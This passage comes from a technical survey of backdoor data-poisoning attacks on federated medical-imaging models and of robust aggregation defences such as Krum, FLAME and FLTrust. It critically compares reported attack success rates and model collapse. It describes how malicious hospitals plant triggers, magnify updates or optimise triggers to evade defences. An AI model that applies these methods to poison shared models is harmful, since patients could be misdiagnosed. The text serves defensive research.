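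An attacker could exploit an accidental trigger without poisoning anything, by adding the mark to a patient's image. Planting a backdoor that responds to a common mark is riskier for the attacker, because ordinary images would activate it and the resulting errors might reveal it. Accidental triggers also make planted ones harder to identify. A tool that searches for small patterns that change a model's answer may well find an accidental trigger, such as a ruler, and investigators would then have to work out whether someone had deliberately trained the model to respond to it.

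### Two experiments on brain tumours

Coduri divided 4,568 MRI images among four simulated hospitals and kept 1,311 for testing. Each image showed one of three types of tumour or no tumour. All four hospitals took part in each of 20 rounds of FedAvg. Malicious hospitals added the white square to 30, 60 or 90 percent of their images and relabelled those images "no tumour", but did not magnify their updates. The experiments used two networks pre-trained on everyday photographs, VGG-16 (about 134 million parameters) and MobileNetV2 (about 2 million).

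The table gives the results when the hospitals retrained the entire network. Each range covers the three poisoning levels, and the attack success rates count only test patients who had a tumour.

| Network and mix of diagnoses | Malicious hospitals | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same mix everywhere | 0 of 4 | 94% | not reported |
| | 1 of 4 | 83–92% | 29–44% |
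| | 2 of 4 | 84–92% | 99–100% |
| VGG-16, different mixes | 0 of 4 | 92% | not reported |
| | 1 of 4 | 86–92% | 18–19% |
| | 2 of 4 | 88–92% | 99–100% |
| MobileNetV2, same mix everywhere | 0 of 4 | 98% | not reported |
| | 1 of 4 | 96–98% | 41–69% |
| | 2 of 4 | 93–97% | 93–97% |
| MobileNetV2, different mixes | 0 of 4 | 98% | not reported |
| | 1 of 4 | 98% | 45–53% |
| | 2 of 4 | 96–98% | 88–90% |

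When two of the four hospitals were malicious, the backdoor worked on almost all tumour patients, usually with little loss of accuracy. Most research assumes an honest majority, which this setup lacks. With one malicious hospital, the backdoor worked on between about a fifth and two thirds of tumour patients.

Coduri did not report how often the unattacked models labelled patched tumours "no tumour", but their clean accuracy puts a rough upper limit on that rate. MobileNetV2 made about 25 mistakes on the test set. Even if all of them were tumours labelled as healthy, that would be under 3 percent of the 906 tumour patients, so its attack success rates of 41 percent or more are clearly an effect of the attack. For VGG-16 with different mixes of diagnoses, the same calculation gives a limit of about 11 percent, so a success rate of 18 or 19 percent is a fairly weak effect. The attacker in that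 test also held only 21 percent of the images, instead of 25, which reduced its weight in the average.

With a lone attacker and the same mix of diagnoses at every hospital, the attack's success rate rose when the poisoned share of the attacker's images went from 30 to 60 percent, then fell at 90 percent. Coduri suspects that the most heavily poisoned updates conflicted with the honest ones and partly cancelled out. The drop may also have occurred because a local model trained with 90 percent of its images relabelled "no tumour" can be fairly accurate by giving that answer for every image, so learning the square improves its accuracy less.

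Sudheer and colleagues used a larger federation, dividing 3,064 brain MRI images of three tumour types among ten hospitals in uneven proportions. During the first 30 of 40 rounds, two of the hospitals added the grid trigger to 15 percent of their images and labelled those images "glioma". At the end of training, the attack success rate was 94.13 percent and clean accuracy was 86.13 percent, compared with 86.30 percent for a model trained without an attack. On a second dataset, which also included healthy patients, the attack had a 95 percent success rate and clean accuracy was 89.33 percent.

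Unlike Coduri, they also tested the trigger on an unattacked model, which labelled 27.41 percent of the triggered images "glioma". Ordinary misdiagnosis probably explains only part of this, because even the attacked models wrongly labelled only 5 to 9 percent of clean images "glioma" in the runs where they measured it. The bright corners and the cross seem to cause some misclassification even without poisoning, so the poisoning added about 67 percentage points to the success rate, rather than 94.

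The backdoor attack's success rate was 53 percent with one malicious hospital out of ten, 95.5 percent with two and 98 percent with three. Fifteen rounds of honest training after the malicious hospitals stopped attacking at round 25 lowered the success rate only from 95.5 to 87 percent.

Sudheer and colleagues attribute the attack's strength to the match between the corner patches and the transformer's squares. A conventional single patch reached 21 percent, a trigger split between the attackers reached 67 percent, and the full grid reached 100 percent. However, the cross alone, which does not fill any of the squares, reached 94 percent, slightly more than the 91.5 percent for the corner patches alone. The grid may work well because it is large and conspicuous. A fairer test would compare aligned and misaligned patches of the same size.

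The reported success rates also vary between tables for what appears to be the same experiment. With two attackers and no defence, the rate ranges from 94 to 100 percent. With a defence that discards extreme values before averaging, it is 71 percent in one table and 99 percent in another. The large difference between one attacker and two is therefore more credible than differences of a few percentage points.

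### Training only part of the network

Hospitals often save computing time by keeping most of a pre-trained network fixed, or frozen, and training only the last layers, which turn the extracted features into a diagnosis. This also makes a backdoor harder to plant, because the attacker cannot train the earlier layers to detect the trigger, a white square. The last layers must detect it from whatever trace it leaves in features learned for other purposes.

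Coduri first measured the effect of freezing the earlier layers without federated training, poisoning 10 percent of a single dataset. Freezing lowered the attack success rate from 99.9 to 9.3 percent for VGG-16 and from 98.9 to 30.7 percent for MobileNetV2. In the federation with one malicious hospital out of four, the rates with freezing were 8 to 18 percent for VGG-16 and 20 to 51 percent for MobileNetV2. But freezing also lowered accuracy from 94 to 86 percent for VGG-16 and from 98 to 74 percent for MobileNetV2 when there was no attack and every hospital had the same mix of diagnoses. MobileNetV2's attack success rates are hard to interpret because a model that misreads a quarter of its scans will label some tumours "no tumour" even without the square.

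The protection also depends on the attacker using an ordinary patch. Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues (2026), in *Let's focus*, designed an attack for federations that share a frozen feature extractor, which the server has trained on public data. The attacker uses a method called Grad-CAM to find the regions of an image that most affect the network's answer. It replaces those regions with random noise, then adjusts the noise step by step to minimise

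$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \cos\!\big(\nabla_W \ell(\tilde{B}, y_t),\; \nabla_W \ell(T, y_t)\big)$$

Here $\tilde{B}$ is a batch of altered images, $T$ is a batch of genuine images from the target class $y_t$, and $\ell$ is the network's error when $y_t$ is taken as the correct label. The gradient $\nabla_W \ell$ determines how training on a batch would change the network's parameters $W$. When the gradients for $\tilde{B}$ and $T$ point in the same direction, the altered images affect the network in much the same way as genuine images of the target class. The attacker therefore covers up the evidence for the true diagnosis with features that the frozen layers already associate with another diagnosis.

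In Arazzi and colleagues' standard set-up, one of ten participants was malicious and about 1 percent of the images were poisoned. On everyday photographs, conventional patches succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. They also tested their own attack on three medical datasets (colorectal tissue, retinal scans and kidney cells) and report that the results confirmed those on photographs. The attack's average success rate across all their experiments was about 80 percent.

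It is unclear how much of this success comes from a backdoor. The trigger is made separately for each image and contains features associated with the target class, so it might also fool a model that was never poisoned. That would be an evasion attack, which alters an image to deceive an already trained model. The main comparison includes the accuracy of an unattacked model but not how often the trigger fools it, so it cannot separate the backdoor's effect from evasion.

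In Khan and colleagues' study, the hospitals train even less. The study used MedCLIP and PLIP, two medical versions of CLIP, a model that converts images and text into comparable lists of numbers. To diagnose an X-ray, CLIP compares it with a short text for each possible diagnosis and picks the closest. In prompt learning, CLIP itself stays frozen, and the hospitals train only a small set of numbers, the prompt, which is added to each text. The server averages the hospitals' prompts. A malicious hospital trains its prompt on patched X-rays with false labels, which moves the text for the target diagnosis closer to images that contain the patch.

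The federated results come from simulations with fewer than ten participants, and the paper does not state how many were malicious. The table compares these results with those of a similar attack on pooled data. The attack success rates are averages over attacks on different target classes.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, pooled | Clean accuracy, federated | Attack success, pooled | Attack success, federated |
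|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA18, chest X-rays | 49.53% | 62.80% | 100% | 61.07% |
| COVID-X, chest X-rays | 81.75% | 81.80% | 99.85% | 50.00% |
| Kather, colorectal tissue | 89.46% | 90.81% | 97.36% | 27.71% |

Averaging clearly weakened the attack, and raising the poisoned share to 50 percent did not restore it to the pooled level. The COVID result may show no backdoor at all. Suppose researchers patch every test image for a two-class model, first with "COVID" as the target and then with "healthy". If the patch has no effect, the two success rates add up to 100 percent, so their average is exactly 50 percent. Khan and colleagues do not say whether they excluded images already in the target class, which would change this calculation. For three classes, as in RSNA18, the same reasoning gives 33 percent, well below the measured 61 percent.

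### Telling a backdoor from a collapsed model

Heavy poisoning can make a model give the same answer to every image, like the invented "always normal" model in the earlier table. This is called collapse, and Coduri's results include examples. When two of four hospitals poisoned 90 percent of their images and trained only the last layers of MobileNetV2, with different mixes of diagnoses, the success rate was 100 percent and clean accuracy was 30.9 percent. The model was labelling every patient "no tumour", so its clean accuracy equalled the share of healthy patients in the test set (405 of 1,311).

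A collapsed model is fairly easy to recognise from published numbers. Its accuracy equals the share of test images in one class. Its attack success rate is 100 percent if that class is the target and 0 percent otherwise. Neither number changes when the attacker makes the trigger stronger. Sudheer and colleagues use a measure that exposes collapse directly:

$$S = \text{ASR} - \text{FTR}$$

ASR is the attack success rate, and FTR, the false target rate, is the share of clean images that the model wrongly assigns to the target class. If both rates exclude images that truly belong to the target class, a model that always chooses that class scores 100% on each, so $S$ is zero. For the grid attack with two malicious hospitals, $S$ was about 89 percentage points.

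The check matters most for *Secure yet fragile*, in which Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) trained CLIP models in a federation of five participants. Most of the paper concerns evasion attacks, but one experiment plants a backdoor, using three collections of small medical images: OrganAMNIST (organs on CT scans), PathMNIST (colorectal tissue) and TissueMNIST (kidney cells). The image encoder stayed frozen, and each participant's data came mostly from one class. The paper does not state what the trigger was, which class it targeted, how many participants were malicious or how much data those participants poisoned.

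They compared FedAvg with three variants. FedProx adds a penalty that keeps each participant's parameters close to the shared model. In FedBN, each site keeps its own version of the layers that adjust the scale of the network's internal values. In FedPer, each site keeps its own final classification layers. The table gives the range of results across three attack strengths.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy without attack | Clean accuracy after attack | Attack success rate |
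|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrganAMNIST | FedAvg | 90.1% | 33.2% | 70.8% |
| | FedProx | 76.1% | 60.7–65.3% | 41.0–50.2% |
| | FedBN | 72.9% | 44.7–45.3% | 47.9–59.2% |
| | FedPer | 40.8% | 32.7–40.6% | 0% |
| PathMNIST | FedAvg | 84.7% | 18.7% | 99.9% |
| | FedProx | 75.5% | 76.0–76.3% | 50.7–56.0% |
| | FedBN | 72.9% | 37.3–41.5% | 49.1–65.8% |
| | FedPer | 75.8% | 82.2–83.0% | 9.4–11.4% |
| TissueMNIST | FedAvg | 59.0% | 32.07% | 100% |
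| | FedProx | 46.0% | 43.5–45.0% | 99.8–100% |
| | FedBN | 41.7% | 41.2–41.9% | 97.0–99.7% |
| | FedPer | 46.0% | 32.07% | 100% |

On TissueMNIST, the FedAvg model appears to have collapsed to giving every image the same label. Its accuracy is 32.07 percent and the success rate 100 percent at all three strengths. FedPer, a different method, gives the same two numbers, and two separately trained models are very unlikely to have exactly the same accuracy unless both have collapsed. Fime and colleagues also tested a defence against evasion on the FedAvg model, without a backdoor, and accuracy on TissueMNIST was again 32.07 percent under all four attacks at all three strengths.

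Confirming this would require comparing the accuracy with the class frequencies. If the model collapsed to predicting a single class, that class should contain about 15,163 of TissueMNIST's 47,280 test images. Fime and colleagues do not give the class counts, so collapse is the most likely explanation but remains unconfirmed.

The FedPer result is also odd because a malicious participant would have no way to pass a backdoor to the others. As described, the method freezes the encoder and each participant keeps its own classification layers, so the server has no trained parameters to average. The 100 percent figure must come from something else, such as a collapse at each site or a test of the attacker's own model.

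FedAvg on PathMNIST probably also collapsed almost completely, since its accuracy fell from 84.7 to 18.7 percent while nearly every triggered image received the target label. On OrganAMNIST, the success rate was 70.8 percent, so the model did not always give the same answer, but its accuracy fell by 57 points, which any hospital that tested the model would notice. This damage resembles untargeted poisoning more than a hidden backdoor.

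FedProx provides better evidence. On PathMNIST its accuracy did not fall, yet the trigger worked on more than half of the images. The unattacked model misclassified about a quarter of the test set. Even if it had put all of those images in the target class, the baseline success rate would be only around 30 percent. On TissueMNIST, FedProx lost between one and three points of accuracy and the trigger worked almost every time. That model was already wrong more than half the time, so ordinary errors may account for much of the success rate, though probably not all. FedBN shows a similar pattern on TissueMNIST.

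These results also limit what we can conclude about frozen layers from Coduri's experiments. Fime and colleagues froze the encoder too, and their FedProx model still appears to have acquired a backdoor. Without a description of their trigger, we cannot tell whether it was larger than Coduri's square or easier for CLIP to detect.

### How closely the simulations resemble a real consortium

The simulated federations are similar in size to many hospital projects, with between four and ten participants, and in Coduri's experiments every hospital takes part in every round. Starting from a pre-trained network is also common in medical imaging. The attacks in the brain-tumour experiments are plausible too, since they used only data poisoning.

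The simulated differences between hospitals are much less realistic. Some of the researchers gave each simulated hospital a different mix of diagnoses, but real hospitals also differ in the ways that Utrecht and Heidelberg did. These additional differences could make a malicious update harder to spot, but they could also weaken the backdoor, because the trigger would look different after each hospital had processed its images.

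Image processing alone can greatly reduce a trigger's success rate. Sudheer and colleagues added their grid to images that were already 64 pixels wide, so the corner patches lined up exactly with the transformer's squares. When they randomly cropped and resized triggered images by up to 10 percent, the success rate fell from 97 to 52.5 percent. Reducing a full-size chest X-ray from 2,000 pixels wide to the 224 pixels that many networks use would shrink a 4-pixel square to less than half a pixel. An attacker would have to know the processing steps and draw a square large enough to survive them, and a larger square would be easier to see.

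Some of the poisoning would also be hard to conceal. If a hospital relabelled 90 percent of its brain scans "no tumour", its summary statistics would look very strange to partners who expected a cancer centre. Relabelling 15 percent, as in the grid attack, would be easier to explain as a difference in its patients.

The results with one attacker are the most relevant to a consortium of mostly honest hospitals. In Coduri's four-hospital federation, the attack success rate was 18 to 69 percent when the hospitals trained the whole network. In the grid attack, it was 53 percent among ten hospitals. Neither study tested model replacement, which might raise those rates considerably in federations this small.

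## Combining updates so that one hospital cannot dominate

Choosing different weights for FedAvg cannot stop an attacker from magnifying its update. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that one participant can force any weighted sum of updates to equal whatever it likes, provided it knows the other updates and its own weight is not zero. The server instead needs robust aggregation, which limits or ignores updates far from the rest. Many papers call this "Byzantine-robust" because a participant that may send anything, through malice or a fault, is called Byzantine.

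The server needs each hospital's individual update to apply such a rule, which conflicts with secure aggregation, where the server receives only the sum of the updates. Several of the rules have mathematical proofs, but these mostly concern whether training still lowers the model's error. A backdoored model that reads ordinary X-rays well meets that standard, so measured attack success rates are better evidence than these proofs of whether a rule stops backdoors.

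### One parameter, five hospitals

Suppose five hospitals with equal weights each send an update for one parameter. Four are honest and send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which have a mean of 1.1. The fifth is malicious and sends either −3 or 1.3.

| Rule | Result with −3 | Result with 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.28 | 1.14 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest values | 1.00 | 1.13 |
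| Krum | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clipping to the median size, then averaging | 0.60 | 1.04 |

The value −3 reduces the mean by three quarters but hardly affects the median. The value 1.3 lies within the range of the honest values, so it does not stand out under either rule. It moves the mean from 1.10 to 1.14 and the median from 1.05 to 1.10. Such a small shift in one parameter is harmless, but a network has millions of parameters, and an attacker can shift many of them slightly in the directions that encode a trigger.

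The trimmed mean can also exclude honest hospitals' updates. In the example, it drops the honest value 1.4 in both cases, and in the second it keeps the attacker's 1.3.

### Median and trimmed mean

Both rules treat every parameter separately. If $\Delta_{i,j}$ is hospital $i$'s update for parameter $j$ and there are $n$ hospitals, the combined updates are

$$g_j^{\text{med}} = \operatorname{median}\{\Delta_{1,j},\ldots,\Delta_{n,j}\}, \qquad g_j^{\text{trim}} = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n}\sum_{x \in U_j} x$$

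Here $U_j$ contains the values left after the server removes the largest and smallest fraction $\beta$.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed the two rules for sites that each hold $N$ examples drawn from the same distribution. If $f$ of the $n$ sites are malicious, the error of the trimmed mean grows roughly as

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}$$

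For a class of mathematically simple problems, no rule can do fundamentally better. The first term, the damage from the attackers, shrinks as $N$ grows because honest updates based on more data are more alike, which makes malicious updates harder to disguise. But this depends on the sites having the same kind of data. If two hospitals use different scanners, their updates will keep differing however many images each one adds, so malicious updates can still pass as honest ones.

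### Krum

Krum compares whole updates. It gives each one a score, the sum of squared distances to its nearest neighbours:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

The set $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$, where $f$ is the number of attackers the server is meant to tolerate. The server uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. With five hospitals and one attacker, each score is the sum of the squared distances to the two closest updates. The value 1.0 has the lowest score, $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$, so the server selects it, while −3 scores $3.9^2 + 4^2 = 31.21$.

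Scoring each update against only its near neighbours prevents a simple form of collusion. If the scores included every update, one attacker could send an extreme value to pull the group's centre away from the honest updates, and a second could get its update selected by sending exactly that centre.

Blanchard and colleagues proved their guarantee for $2f + 2 < n$, which requires at least five participants for one attacker and seven for two. With four hospitals and one attacker, each hospital's score depends on only one neighbour. That neighbour may be the attacker, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that honest hospitals agree. With five hospitals and one attacker, an honest hospital's score depends on at least one other honest hospital.

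The guarantee also requires honest updates to be identically distributed and close together. With five participants and one attacker, an honest update's typical distance from the true gradient (the average direction of the honest updates) must be less than about 24 percent of the gradient's length. Hospitals with different patients are unlikely to agree so closely. Late in training, the gradient shrinks, so the condition is even harder to meet. Model replacement also works best at this stage.

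Selecting a single update also means that the shared model learns from only one hospital per round, and if that hospital is the attacker, no other update dilutes the attack. Multi-Krum reduces both problems by averaging several of the lowest-scoring updates, typically $n-f$ of them. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a variant that scores each update on its $n-f-1$ nearest neighbours and tolerates any minority of attackers, so three participants are enough, in principle, to withstand one attacker among them.

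### Clipping and noise

Clipping shrinks any update longer than a limit $S$, after which the server averages the updates and adds random noise:

$$\Delta_k' = \Delta_k \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \Delta_k' + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

In the one-parameter example, clipping the five updates to their median size of 1.1 turns −3 into −1.1. The average is then 0.60, a little over half of the honest hospitals' average, because clipping limits the size of a malicious update without changing its direction. Clipping protects small federations least, as the earlier calculation showed.

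Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD* that a tighter limit on update size also shrinks honest hospitals' updates and slows training, yet can still leave part of the malicious contribution in the model.

Centred clipping is a variant that measures distance from a reference point $v$, such as the previous round's combined update, and moves the point towards the clipped updates:

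$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k (\Delta_k - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_k - v \rVert}\right)$$

The server shrinks an update's contribution when the update is farther than the radius $\tau$ from the reference. Honest updates that share a common direction lose less than they would under ordinary clipping, because the server limits only their difference from the reference.

The noise is meant to blur the small parameter changes that encode the trigger. This works only if it damages the backdoor more than it damages the model's ability to diagnose, which is doubtful when the trigger is a white square and the disease is pneumonia. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) reports that when noise is the only defence, the amount needed to remove a backdoor badly damages ordinary performance.

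### Clustering with FLAME

FLAME combines three steps to reduce the noise it needs. The server first compares the directions of the updates using cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two updates. Scaling an update does not change its direction, so it gives the attacker no advantage at this step. The server then uses the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN to find one dense group containing more than half of the participants, and discards the updates from everyone else.

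Next, the server clips the remaining updates to the median length $S_t$ of all the updates it received, including the discarded ones. As long as most participants are honest, the attacker cannot push this median above the range of honest lengths. Finally, the server averages the clipped updates and adds noise with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \lambda S_t, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

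The quantities $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ come from differential privacy, a method for making a model depend very little on any single training example. If the model would be almost the same without the poisoned images, it cannot have learned much from them. Nguyen and colleagues prove their result for linear models and rely on experiments for deep networks.

FLAME assumes that honest updates point in similar directions. In a federation of four, the cluster must contain at least three hospitals. If one of the four is malicious and another is a children's hospital with unusual X-rays, only two similar hospitals remain, so the cluster must include the attacker or the children's hospital, unless the algorithm finds no cluster. An attacker can also imitate the honest majority. *Hammer and Anvil* defeated FLAME with two malicious participants out of 20. It optimised their updates to stay close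 in direction to the accepted cluster and to be as long as the clipping allowed.

### A trusted reference dataset

FLTrust, which Cao and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives the server a small set of clean examples. The server trains the current model on them and compares each hospital's update with its own. It gives more weight to updates that agree with its own, and rescales them so that a hospital gains no influence by magnifying its update. Because the server doesn't judge updates by comparing hospitals with each other, the method does not inherently need a majority of them to be honest.

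The method needs images that the server can hold. Dao and colleagues object that this contradicts the privacy guarantee at the core of federated learning. A hospital federation might use a public collection of chest X-rays, but it would have to represent every member. If it contained only adults, the server could give little weight to an honest update from a children's hospital. A backdoored update may also match the reference quite well, because most of the attacker's training data consists of ordinary images with correct labels.

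### Learning rates based on signs

The robust learning rate uses only the direction in which each hospital wants to move a parameter. The server adds up the signs, counting +1 for an increase and −1 for a decrease, and sets its own learning rate for that parameter:

$$\eta_j = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_k \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_{k,j})\right| \geq \theta \\ -\eta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

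If enough hospitals agree on which direction to move a parameter, it moves by the average of their updates. Otherwise, it moves in the opposite direction to that average. The idea is that the parameters that encode a backdoor do little for honest hospitals' own patients, so those hospitals disagree about them and only the attackers push them consistently in one direction.

The threshold $\theta$ is hard to choose in a small federation. When the malicious value is −3, the signs add up to 3. With a threshold of 3, the server keeps the average of 0.28, so the attacker still cancels most of the honest movement. With a threshold of 4, the server reverses the average to −0.28, even though all four honest hospitals sent positive values.

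Differences between hospitals' patients create the same problem without an attacker, because they make honest hospitals disagree more often. Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning*, tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with one attacker among ten participants. When the participants had fairly similar data, the rule lowered the attack's success from 90 to 20 percent, and accuracy fell only from 76 to 74 percent. With the most dissimilar data they tried, the attack's success fell from 91 to 30 percent on average, with large differences between runs, and accuracy fell from 72 to 57 percent.

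The loss was also very uneven across classes. In the test with the most dissimilar data, the gap between the best- and worst-recognised classes grew from 57 to 90 percentage points, so the defended model recognised at most about a tenth of the images in its worst class. In a diagnostic model, that class could be a disease that only one hospital treats.

### Few hospitals of unequal size

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested eight aggregation rules on medical data split by where they actually came from: heart disease records from four hospitals, breast cancer survival data from six regions, and photographs of skin lesions from six centres. All the attacks were untargeted, so the results concern accuracy, not backdoors.

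Several rules lose their guarantees or become identical when there are so few hospitals. With four, trimming the highest and lowest values leaves two whose mean is the median, so the trimmed mean and the median are the same rule. Krum's guarantee does not cover even one attacker among four hospitals, and among six it covers one but not two. Bulyan, which applies Krum repeatedly and then trims, needs at least seven hospitals to tolerate one attacker.

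A rule can still work in practice when the condition is not met. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested a backdoor in a federation of four participants that predicted aircraft-engine faults. The attack success rate was 94.9 percent with FedAvg, 49.8 percent with the median or trimmed mean, and 6.4 percent with Krum. Krum achieved this with fewer participants than its proof requires, but its performance against untargeted attacks varied widely between runs.

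If the server weights a robust rule by the number of images, a large hospital can control the result. To find a weighted median, the server sorts the hospitals' values and adds up their weights until it reaches half of the total. If one hospital has more than half of the images, that halfway point always falls on its value, so the server adopts that hospital's value for every parameter. In the skin-lesion data, one centre has 53.4 percent of the training images. Under the weighted median, it determined the shared model almost entirely, even when nobody was attacking, and the other five centres gained practically nothing by taking part. When the large centre attacked, accuracy fell to about 12 percent, close to guessing.

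A small hospital could gain the same control by exaggerating how many images it holds. Giving every hospital equal weight prevents this but makes less use of the large hospitals' data. With plain averaging and no attacker, accuracy on skin lesions was 54.8 percent when updates were weighted by size and 49.6 percent when they were not. Malkani recommends filtering the updates without regard to size, then weighting those that remain. With the trimmed mean, this limited the damage from an attack by the largest centre to 3 percentage points, compared with 25 for the weighted median. These figures exclude the loss of the centre's honest data.

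### Honest hospitals that look like attackers

The median, trimmed mean and Krum all rely heavily on honest participants having similar data, and their robustness is unclear when the data differ, according to *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025). The table gives Malkani's skin-lesion results for these methods on data from real hospitals, with no attacker and no weighting by size. Accuracy is averaged across lesion types so that common types do not dominate. The figures are low partly because the centres trained only the last layer of a pre-trained network.

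| Rule | Accuracy over all patients | Accuracy at the worst-served centre |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 49.6% | 43.8% |
| Centred clipping | 49.4% | 43.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 48.0% | 36.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 46.5% | 39.5% |
| Median | 44.3% | 37.1% |
| Krum | 23.2% | 17.7% |

Multi-Krum lowered average accuracy only slightly, but it excluded one honest centre completely, and accuracy at the worst-served centre fell by seven points. Krum cut overall accuracy by more than half. Centred clipping barely lowered accuracy, probably because it reduces the influence of distant updates without discarding them.

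The median and similar rules discount whichever hospital sends updates furthest from the others, whether it is small or large. In the heart data this was the Swiss hospital, with 30 training patients, and its influence under the median fell to about half of an equal share. In the skin-lesion data it was the largest centre, whose influence also fell to about half. The smallest centre there gained influence, and accuracy on its patients rose from 76.6 to 91.3 percent under the geometric median, which picks the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

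Robust rules for combining updates can help some patients while harming others, but they do not always lower average accuracy. On heart data from four hospitals, the unweighted median raised average accuracy from 70.9 to 72.8 percent and improved results at the worst-served hospital. A federation can find out which hospitals a rule harms only by measuring accuracy at each one.

Heterogeneity also lets an attacker's update deviate further from the average without standing out. One of Malkani's attacks set each parameter one standard deviation below the honest average, much like the value 1.3 in the worked example. On the heart data, accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital fell by 9.5 points under the median but by only 0.3 under plain averaging. With so few hospitals, one well-placed value can change which values lie in the middle and so shift the median.

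### Comparisons under common conditions

New defences usually look good in the papers that introduce them, partly because each group chooses its own attacks and settings. BackFed, the software suite from Dao and colleagues, tests defences under the same conditions. Ten of 100 participants were malicious, the server drew ten participants at random each round, and the attack lasted 300 rounds. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. IBA, like A3FL, optimises the trigger. The final column comes from a separate test in which the attackers took part in one round and magnified their updates.

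| Rule | Fixed patch | Edge case | A3FL | IBA | Patch, one magnified attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Median | 59.5% | 50.7% | 98.9% | 100% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 57.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 100% | 75.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | 35.4% | 60.5% | 100% | not reported |
| Clipping | 48.9% | 46.8% | 90.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
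| FLAME | 84.2% | 58.0% | 99.6% | 100% | not reported |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 2.8% | 64.5% | 60.8% | 0.0% |

The median and trimmed mean did not protect against the patch when the attackers spread the attack over many rounds. The trimmed mean made the attack more successful, possibly because the extreme values it removed came mostly from honest participants with unusual data. The trimmed mean worked far better against magnified updates, which are easier to tell apart from honest ones.

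Krum nearly eliminated the ordinary patch attack but failed against magnified updates, because several malicious participants sent similar updates, which became each other's nearest neighbours. Multi-Krum's results somewhat overstate how well it would work in practice, because Dao and colleagues told the server how many malicious updates to expect in each round.

Although the table shows low attack success rates for the robust learning rate, the rates varied widely between rounds. Each attack in the table reached 100 percent success in at least one round. A federation that released its model after such a round would distribute a fully working backdoor.

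No rule for combining updates stopped IBA. But its optimised triggers could fool the CIFAR-10 model up to 60 percent of the time before any poisoning began. That part of its success comes from an evasion attack, which no way of combining updates could be expected to prevent.

Performance also varies with the data. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters divided by writer, Krum reduced the success rate of the fixed-patch attack from 65.2 to 0.2 percent. But attacks with edge-case triggers succeeded 96.5 percent of the time under Krum, compared with 91.6 percent under FedAvg. The robust learning rate reduced the success rates of both attacks almost to zero.

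BackFed did not test FLTrust, because BackFed's server has no clean data, which FLTrust needs. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) included FLTrust in a comparison where four of the 100 participants were malicious and, again, ten took part per round. The attackers used a small patch and did not magnify their updates. One of the datasets was Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

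| Defence | Attack success, Fashion-MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Malicious updates accepted, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 1.4% | 9.4% | 5% | 84.5% |
| FLTrust | 2.7% | 20.6% | 64% | 86.5% |
| FLAME | 1.7% | 27.7% | 22% | 81.5% |
| Clipping with noise | 66.2% | 71.5% | 100% | 86.6% |

Multi-Krum again did well against a fixed patch. FLTrust accepted most of the malicious updates on CIFAR-10 but kept the attack's success rate fairly low, presumably because it gave those updates little weight or limited their size. Clipping updates and adding noise mostly failed to stop the attack at a setting mild enough to preserve accuracy.

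FLAME performed very differently in the two comparisons. In BackFed's fixed-patch test, it caught only about 12 percent of malicious updates, and 96 percent of the updates it discarded in rounds with an attacker were honest. In the later comparison, it rejected 78 percent of malicious updates. BackFed had more attackers, and they poisoned 20 of every 64 images, compared with 5 of 64 in the later CIFAR-10 test. The trigger and other settings also differed, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. FLAME's success on one benchmark is weak evidence that it would protect a hospital federation.

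Lian and colleagues also found that splitting a trigger among several attackers did not help it evade these defences. On CIFAR-10, split triggers succeeded 3.0 to 8.8 percent of the time against Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust, less often than the complete trigger. In their experiments without defences, most of the advantage that earlier papers had credited to splitting came from using more attackers.

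### Results on medical data

In Malkani's attacked runs with one malicious participant out of six, plain averaging lost 9.4 points of accuracy on skin lesions and 8.8 points on breast cancer survival, where accuracy means how well the model ranked patients' risk. The unweighted robust rules generally did much better. Losses across the robust rules were 2.2 to 5.5 points on skin lesions and 1.5 to 2.9 points on breast cancer survival. With four hospitals and heart data, the unweighted robust rules gave no clear benefit, losing 6.0 to 8.4 points compared with 6.6 for plain averaging.

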